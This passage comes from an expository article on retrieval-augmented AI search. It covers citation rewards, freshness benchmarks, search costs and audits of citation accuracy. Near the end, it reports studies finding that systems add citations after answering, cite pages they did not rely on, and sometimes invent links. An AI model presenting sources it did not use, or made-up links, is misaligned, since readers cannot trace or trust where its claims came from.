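Perplexity's citation score fell from 90 percent on the first test to 28 percent on this one. Wang and colleagues think this is because it cites only some of what it retrieves and leaves other statements unsourced. An agent can therefore cite accurately but leave much of its report uncheckable. Only 3 to 7 percent of statements contradicted their own sources, so most failures were claims that the reader could not confirm from the link. Paywalls and misplaced citations also lowered the scores.

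### Do rewards for correct answers improve citations?

The rewards for Search-R1, DeepResearcher and Tongyi DeepResearch depend on the final answer and, for DeepResearcher, its format. If two attempts both answer "Otto Knows", but one cites a page that confirms every clue and the other cites nothing, both earn a reward of 1, so training does not favor the one with the citation. An attempt that included the false claim about the Chainsmokers' Grammy would also earn 1, and training would make that claim slightly more likely, along with everything else in the attempt.

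Such rewards do help indirectly, because a model must find real evidence to answer questions it cannot answer from memory. Zheng and colleagues give examples in which DeepResearcher checked a correct answer against a second source or declined to answer when it found nothing. But declining earns no more than a wrong answer under their reward, and they observe that current metrics give no credit for it. A model that learns to find evidence also does not necessarily learn to show it to the reader.

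Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues could not score Tongyi DeepResearch and DeepResearcher on reference accuracy, because both often failed to format their citations properly. These failures are weak evidence about the reward itself, because both models are small and were trained mainly on questions with short answers. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning, and its agent does cite sources, but outsiders do not know what the reward included.

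A more direct approach is to reward the citations too. Zheng and colleagues expected long answers to need a more sophisticated reward, and cite OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025). *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases the reward on rubrics, which list what a good report should do. It describes a dataset, ResearchQA, with 21,400 research questions and seven or eight rubric items for each, some of which check for specific citations. This encourages the model to cite sources, but it could also encourage the cherry-picking that WebGPT's developers had warned about.

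## Freshness, cost and checkable sources in later tests

Early builders promised that developers could update a system without retraining it, that models could be smaller, and that readers could check the sources. Researchers have since tested all three claims, starting with updates.

### Swapping Wikipedia for a newer copy

Lewis and colleagues tried this in the paper that introduced RAG. They listed 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, such as the presidency of Peru, and asked RAG who held each one, once with a 2016 copy of Wikipedia and once with a 2018 copy.

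| Copy of Wikipedia | Named the leader of 2016 | Named the leader of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

Replacing the corpus changed most of RAG's answers without any retraining. Even with the copy of Wikipedia from the right date, RAG still missed about three in ten leaders. With the newer copy, it also named about ten leaders who had left office, perhaps because Wikipedia's pages often mention previous holders of a post, or because BART's parameters held the old names.

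This was a fairly easy test, because Wikipedia's editors overwrite old facts and the swap removed the old copy completely. In a newspaper archive, where nothing is overwritten, an article describing Steve Cowper as governor of Alaska stays alongside the later one about Tony Knowles, and the retriever has to pick the right one.

*StreamingQA* (Liška, Kočiský and colleagues, 2022) tested this harder case with 11 million news articles from 2007 to 2020. Each question came with a date in 2020, and half the questions were about articles from the month before that date. The researchers added new articles to the index as the year went on, and in some versions they also trained the language model on them. The table gives word overlap with the reference answers (F1, out of 100) for machine-written questions about recent events.

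| System | Three quarters out of date | One quarter out of date | Up to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval, model trained on new articles | 19.7 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| RAG, new articles in the index only | 19.7 | 24.6 | 33.7 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, new articles in the index only | 24.7 | 34.1 | 56.5 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, index and model both updated | 24.9 | 34.4 | 58.2 |

Updating the index by one quarter raised Fusion-in-Decoder's score by 22 points, and training the model on the same articles added less than 2. On questions written by people, the extra training added almost 3. It seems to have helped most with famous names. The retriever did slightly worse on these because so many articles mention them, while the knowledge stored in the model's parameters was better for them. Retraining the model from scratch was no better than updating it monthly, which took 95 percent fewer training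 steps per month.

### FreshQA and live search

*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) moved testing to the live web. Its dataset, FreshQA, has 600 questions in four groups. Three are sorted by how fast the answers change. The breed of dog that Elizabeth II was famous for keeping will not change, while the latest winner of the Spiel des Jahres board game award changes every year. The fourth group contains questions with a false premise, such as in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he was not allowed to play.

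The FreshPrompt method sends the question to Google and puts the results in the prompt with their dates, the newest last. All the models answered on the same day, 26 April 2023. Under the strict scoring used here, any false or outdated statement makes the whole answer wrong.

| Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with search | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | 58.7% | 80.2% | 64.3% | 94.4% |
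| Slow-changing | 15.2% | 60.8% | 4.0% | 77.6% |
| Fast-changing | 4.0% | 46.4% | 12.0% | 59.2% |
| False premise | 25.8% | 36.3% | 33.9% | 71.0% |
| All | 26.0% | 56.0% | 28.6% | 75.6% |

Part of GPT-4's gain from search came from answering questions it had otherwise declined, rather than from correcting wrong answers. Without search, it declined to answer 60 percent of the fast-changing questions. With search, it still failed on two in five of them.

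A system could now do well on FreshQA without retrieving anything, because the maintainers update the answers but not the questions, and newer models are trained on much more recent text. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) found in *LiveNewsBench* that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro answered 72 and 74 percent of FreshQA correctly with no internet access.

LiveNewsBench replaces its questions every few months. A language model writes each question from several news articles about one event, and a person checks it. The 200 checked questions in the first release are about events from November and December 2025. The models being tested could make up to five searches and open up to five pages.

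| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.5% | 49.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.0% | 27.0% |

The parameters are the same in both columns, so the comparison clearly shows that retrieval can supply facts that training did not. Some of the right answers without search were good guesses. For example, several models inferred that the US agency that had struck a Venezuelan dock was probably the CIA.

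Chat assistants can also answer questions about news on the day it is published. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six of them 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories. In a comparison with search switched on and off, accuracy was 89 to 97 percent with search and 51 to 61 percent without it. Without search, the models could not have read about the events, and blind guessing among five options would give 20 percent, so the options must have contained clues. When the researchers removed the options in a smaller test, accuracy fell by 16 or 17 points on average.

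More than 70 percent of the assistants' errors came from retrieving the wrong source or nothing useful, even though the right article was on the web within hours. The assistants did worst in Hindi, where they scored 79 percent, compared with 89 to 91 percent in the other languages. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

### How a current index can give an old answer

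Almost any step can lead to an outdated answer, beginning with the decision whether to search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces instructions that its researchers extracted from chat assistants. One set tells the model to browse whenever it is "remotely uncertain" that its knowledge is up to date. This sensible rule may not prompt a search for a governor's name that the model learned in training, even if someone else now holds the office.

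Even when the system searches, it may retrieve an old article. An embedding of "Who is governor of Alaska?" is about equally close to an article from 1989 and one from 2001, so the retriever needs other information to choose between them. Liška and colleagues measured the time between the retrieved articles and the one that held the answer. Without dates, the median gap for recent questions was 1,101 days (about three years). Adding dates to the questions and articles cut the gap to 41 days and raised the share of questions with the right article among the top 20 from 43 to 57 percent.

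The search service may also return an old copy of the right page. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) examines how AI search services reuse stored copies by comparing a control answer and a test answer about the same page. It counts the test answer as stale only if the control answer matches the page and the test answer does not. By this measure, Anthropic's service gave stale answers. The results for three other services were inconclusive because stale answers did not clearly outnumber cases in which the control was wrong. Those services also do not disclose when they fetched a page, so users cannot tell when a copy is old.

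The model also has to keep track of the current date. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) includes two-part questions that identify someone or something through a past event, then ask about its current status. Agents often found the date of the past event and then answered as if it were still that date. A strongly worded reminder of the current date in the prompt raised accuracy on these questions, but only to 40.4 percent. Over six days in January 2026, the best models averaged 46 percent on the whole test.

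Retrieved text may conflict with what is stored in a model's parameters, and either can be out of date. REALM kept naming Thatcher as prime minister whichever version of Wikipedia it had. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) concerns the opposite failure, in which an outdated document overrides an answer the model would have got right by itself. Users can make things worse by supplying the old fact. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tests for this with pairs of prompts, one containing the outdated value and the other the current one. Some of the prompts also ask for a source to support the value.

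### What a retrieved answer costs

People who hoped retrieval would allow smaller models usually meant models with fewer parameters. RETRO and Atlas did match or beat far larger models on some tasks, but parameters account for only part of a system's cost. A system with retrieval also needs an index, a search for each question, and a model that reads the results.

Shao and colleagues, who released the open store of 1.4 trillion tokens in 2024, made the best case for the index. As they enlarged the store, language modelling and several question-answering tasks kept improving without an obvious plateau. For the same training budget, a model with a larger store did better. This is plausible because indexing a token takes far less computation than training on it. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter to read a token and six to train on it. Embedding a token with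 a 200-million-parameter retriever therefore takes about 0.4 billion operations, while training a 7-billion-parameter model on it takes 42 billion, roughly a hundred times as many.

Storage compares less favourably, because a store of 1.4 trillion tokens is over 450 times the size of the Wikipedia that RAG searched. RAG's index needed about 100 gigabytes, or 36 after compression. At the same density, the larger index would need about 47 terabytes, or 17 compressed, and it has to be available for every question. Experiments by Singh and colleagues with small models and stores suggest that most developers may not need anything so large.

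Developers who use a commercial search tool pay by the question instead:

cost = (searches × fee) + (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price).

Anthropic's published fee is one cent per search, and its example question about Claude Shannon used 6,039 input tokens. Token prices vary by model and change often, so suppose they are $3 per million for input and $15 per million for output. Suppose also that the question alone takes 100 tokens and the answer 50.

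| | Without search | With one search |
|---|---|---|
| Search fee | – | 1.00 cent |
| Input | 0.03 cents | 1.81 cents |
| Output | 0.08 cents | 0.08 cents |
| Total | 0.11 cents | 2.89 cents |

The answer with search costs about 27 times as much as the one without. Switching to a smaller model at a tenth of the token prices lowers the cost to 1.19 cents, which is still 11 times the cost of asking the larger model without search.

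The same is true for developers who run their own models and pay only for computing. Reading 6,100 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes as much computation as reading 100 tokens with a model of nearly 490 billion parameters. But the smaller model needs much less memory, which matters a lot to anyone with a single graphics processor.

Whether search is worth its price depends on the task. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) tested models on the rules for shipping dangerous goods by sea. On questions that required looking up an entry in the official list, search raised the small GPT-5.4 Mini's score from 32.2 to 81.9 percent, close to what large models scored without search. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, search on the same questions added 5.6 points and multiplied the cost by 538. The multiplier can be this high when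 a model answers in only a few tokens without search but reads a lot of text when it searches.

### Why models kept growing

LiveNewsBench suggests why developers went on building larger models even though a small model with a search engine can beat a large model without one. Qwen3 8B with search scored 49.5 percent, far above GPT-5.2 without search (21.5 percent), but GPT-5.2 with search scored 74.0 percent. Companies that could afford both a large model and retrieval got the best results by combining them.

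Stronger models also tend to benefit more from the text they retrieve. On FreshQA, adding search results raised GPT-3.5's score by 30 points and GPT-4's by 47. An instruction to check each question for a false premise helped both models on questions that had one, but it made GPT-3.5 so much worse on ordinary questions that its overall score fell by 20.8 points, while GPT-4's fell by 0.6.

The number of parameters does not explain all of this, because a model also has to learn to use search, and size does not guarantee that it has. GPT-OSS-120B has about fifteen times as many parameters as Qwen3 8B but scored only 27.0 percent on LiveNewsBench with search. Kimi K2 Thinking, which is much larger than either, scored only 48.0 percent, partly because it wrote its search commands in the wrong format in 44 percent of cases.

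A further reason is that people want models for much more than looking things up. RETRO's store did not help with mathematics problems, and Atlas fell well behind larger models on exam questions. This has not changed much. Zhang and colleagues note that search raised GPT-5's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, only from 24.8 to 30.7 percent. Developers who wanted a model to write software or prove theorems had good reason to keep increasing its size, which also let it recall more facts.

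### Five audits of citations

The third promise was that readers could check an answer's sources. For this to work, the cited pages have to support the answer, and several audits have measured how often they do.

Liu, Zhang and Liang carried out an early one in 2023, in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. They had people check answers from Bing Chat, Perplexity, YouChat and NeevaAI, and used two measures:

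citation recall = (sentences fully supported by their citations) / (all sentences that need support),

citation precision = (citations that support their sentence) / (all citations).

Citation recall averaged 51.5 percent and citation precision 74.5 percent. The engines whose answers raters found most useful tended to have the worst citations, so the raters' impressions were a poor guide to whether they could trust an answer.

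In 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of a news excerpt. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that researchers took excerpts from 200 articles by 20 publishers and asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results. The tools still got more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries wrong, and they rarely declined to answer. Some invented links, and others cited copies of an article on another site. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee an accurate citation.

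In the largest audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026, and 7,583 of them produced an overview. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 single claims and compared each with the full text of every page the overview cited.

| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Supported, at least in general terms | 89.0% |
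| Missing from the cited pages | 7.0% |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% |
| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% |

About one claim in nine was therefore unsupported. For example, one overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to its own source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Human checkers agreed with the language model on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts.

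The true rate of unsupported claims could well be lower. Xu and colleagues did not collect text from sites such as YouTube and Facebook, which some overviews cite. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. Correct weather claims could also fail, because the cited page would show a new temperature by the time the researchers downloaded it. More than half the claims in the climate category failed, mostly for this reason.

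Xu and colleagues found almost no relation between how credible an overview's sources were and how faithfully the overview reported them, so better sources would not necessarily fix the remaining errors.

Two other audits of the same product got much worse results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 overviews on medical questions and estimated that the cited text supported 56.7 percent of the statements it could score. A fifth of all statements were factual but had no citation. Oumi, a company that develops its own model for checking claims, ran questions from SimpleQA through Google and found support for 67 percent of the claims. According to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*, Google objected that the benchmark contains errors. That is a fair complaint about whether the answers were right, but it matters less for whether the linked pages supported them.

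### Why these rates do not form a trend

Placed in order of date, the audits might suggest that citations improved from 2023 to early 2026 and then suddenly got worse.

| Audit | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | Sentences from four answer engines | 51.5% fully supported |
| Columbia Journalism Review, 2025 | Finding the source of a news excerpt | Over 60% wrong |
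| Oumi, 2026 | AI Overviews on SimpleQA questions | 67% supported |
| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | AI Overviews on trending searches | 89.0% supported |
| *Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026 | AI Overviews on medical questions | 56.7% supported |

But the audits measured different things, so their figures could differ even for the same overview. Suppose an overview makes ten claims, six of them with links. For four of those six, the linked page supports the claim, and for a fifth, only a page cited elsewhere in the overview does. The cited pages also support three of the four claims without links. Liu and colleagues' recall would be 40 percent (4 of 10), since it counts a sentence without a citation as unsupported. An audit that checks only linked claims against their own links would report 67 percent (4 of 6). An audit that compares every claim with every cited page, as Xu and colleagues did,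 would report 80 percent (8 of 10).

The health results show how much these choices can matter. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8 percent of the claims in their health overviews, the best of any category, while the medical audit estimated 56.7 percent. Xu's trending health searches produced only 74 overviews and may have been easier. The medical audit also used a stricter automatic judge, HallOumi, and its corrected estimate has a wide margin of error, from 45 to 69 percent. The audit's figure is closer to what a reader would find by clicking the link beside a sentence, and Xu's is closer to what a reader would find by reading all eight or so cited pages.

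How researchers access a product can also change the result. Many use a developer interface because it is easier to automate than a chat window. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds*, reports that citations from OpenAI's interface matched ChatGPT's by site more often than by exact page. On LiveNewsBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82.0 percent with the researchers' own search program and 40.0 percent with Anthropic's.

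Oumi used the same method and questions to test AI Overviews when they ran on Gemini 2 and again when they ran on Gemini 3. The answers became more accurate, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37 to 56 percent, according to The Decoder. This suggests that accuracy can improve while support from the linked pages gets worse. The study comes from one company and covers one kind of question, but it is better evidence of a change over time than any comparison between the audits.

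### Citations added after the answer

When the linked pages do not support a correct answer, the answer must have come from the model's parameters or from a page that the system read but did not cite. Systems therefore probably add some citations to answers that the model would have given anyway. Google has said that its models look for more supporting pages while they write. Even GopherCite, which read search results before answering, produced its quotation after the answer.

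In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), Wallat and colleagues distinguish a correct citation, which supports the statement, from a faithful one, which the model relied on to produce it. In their experiments, up to 57 percent of citations were not faithful, which they call post-rationalization.

A citation added after a model has answered can still be good evidence for someone who only wants to know whether a claim is true. If a model answers from its training that Vesuvius destroyed Pompeii, and the system then finds an encyclopedia article that agrees, the article supports the claim. But a system that searches for a page that agrees with its answer will usually find one among the web's billions of pages, even if the answer is wrong, and it is unlikely to report the pages that disagree. The citation also misleads anyone trying to trace an error, because correcting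 the cited page would not change the answer.

### How often people click

Even a perfect citation helps only the readers who open it, and few do. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary in 1 percent of visits and an ordinary search result in 8 percent. On pages without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15 percent of visits.

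Searches that produce a summary may differ from those that don't, so Pew's figures do not prove that the summaries caused the drop. Xu and colleagues cite stronger evidence from a randomised experiment, in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38 percent and users did not report being more satisfied. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) adds that people who get a written answer are less likely to see its sources.

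The median overview in Xu and colleagues' data made 12 claims and cited 8 pages, so a reader who opens one page can usually confirm only some of the claims. If one visit in a hundred leads to a click, about ten of every 1,000 people who see a false claim will open any source, and some of those will open the wrong one. Claims that their cited sources contradict are the most troubling, because the correct information is on the cited page and almost nobody will see it.

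The links are useful even though readers rarely click them. Xu and colleagues could test 98,020 claims only because Google had attached sources to them, and nobody could check an answer generated from a model's parameters alone in the same way. So far, though, researchers with automated tools have used the links to check claims far more systematically than the intended readers have.
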